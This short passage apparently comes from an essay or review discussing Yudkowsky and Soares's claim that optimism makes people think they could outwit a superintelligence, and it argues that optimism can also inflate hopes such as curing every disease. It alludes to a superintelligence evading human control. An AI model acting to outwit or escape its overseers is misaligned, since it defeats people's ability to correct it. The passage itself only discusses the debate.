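Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that optimism may be one reason people imagine they could outwit a superintelligence. But optimism could just as easily lead people to expect too much from one, such as a cure for every disease within a few years.
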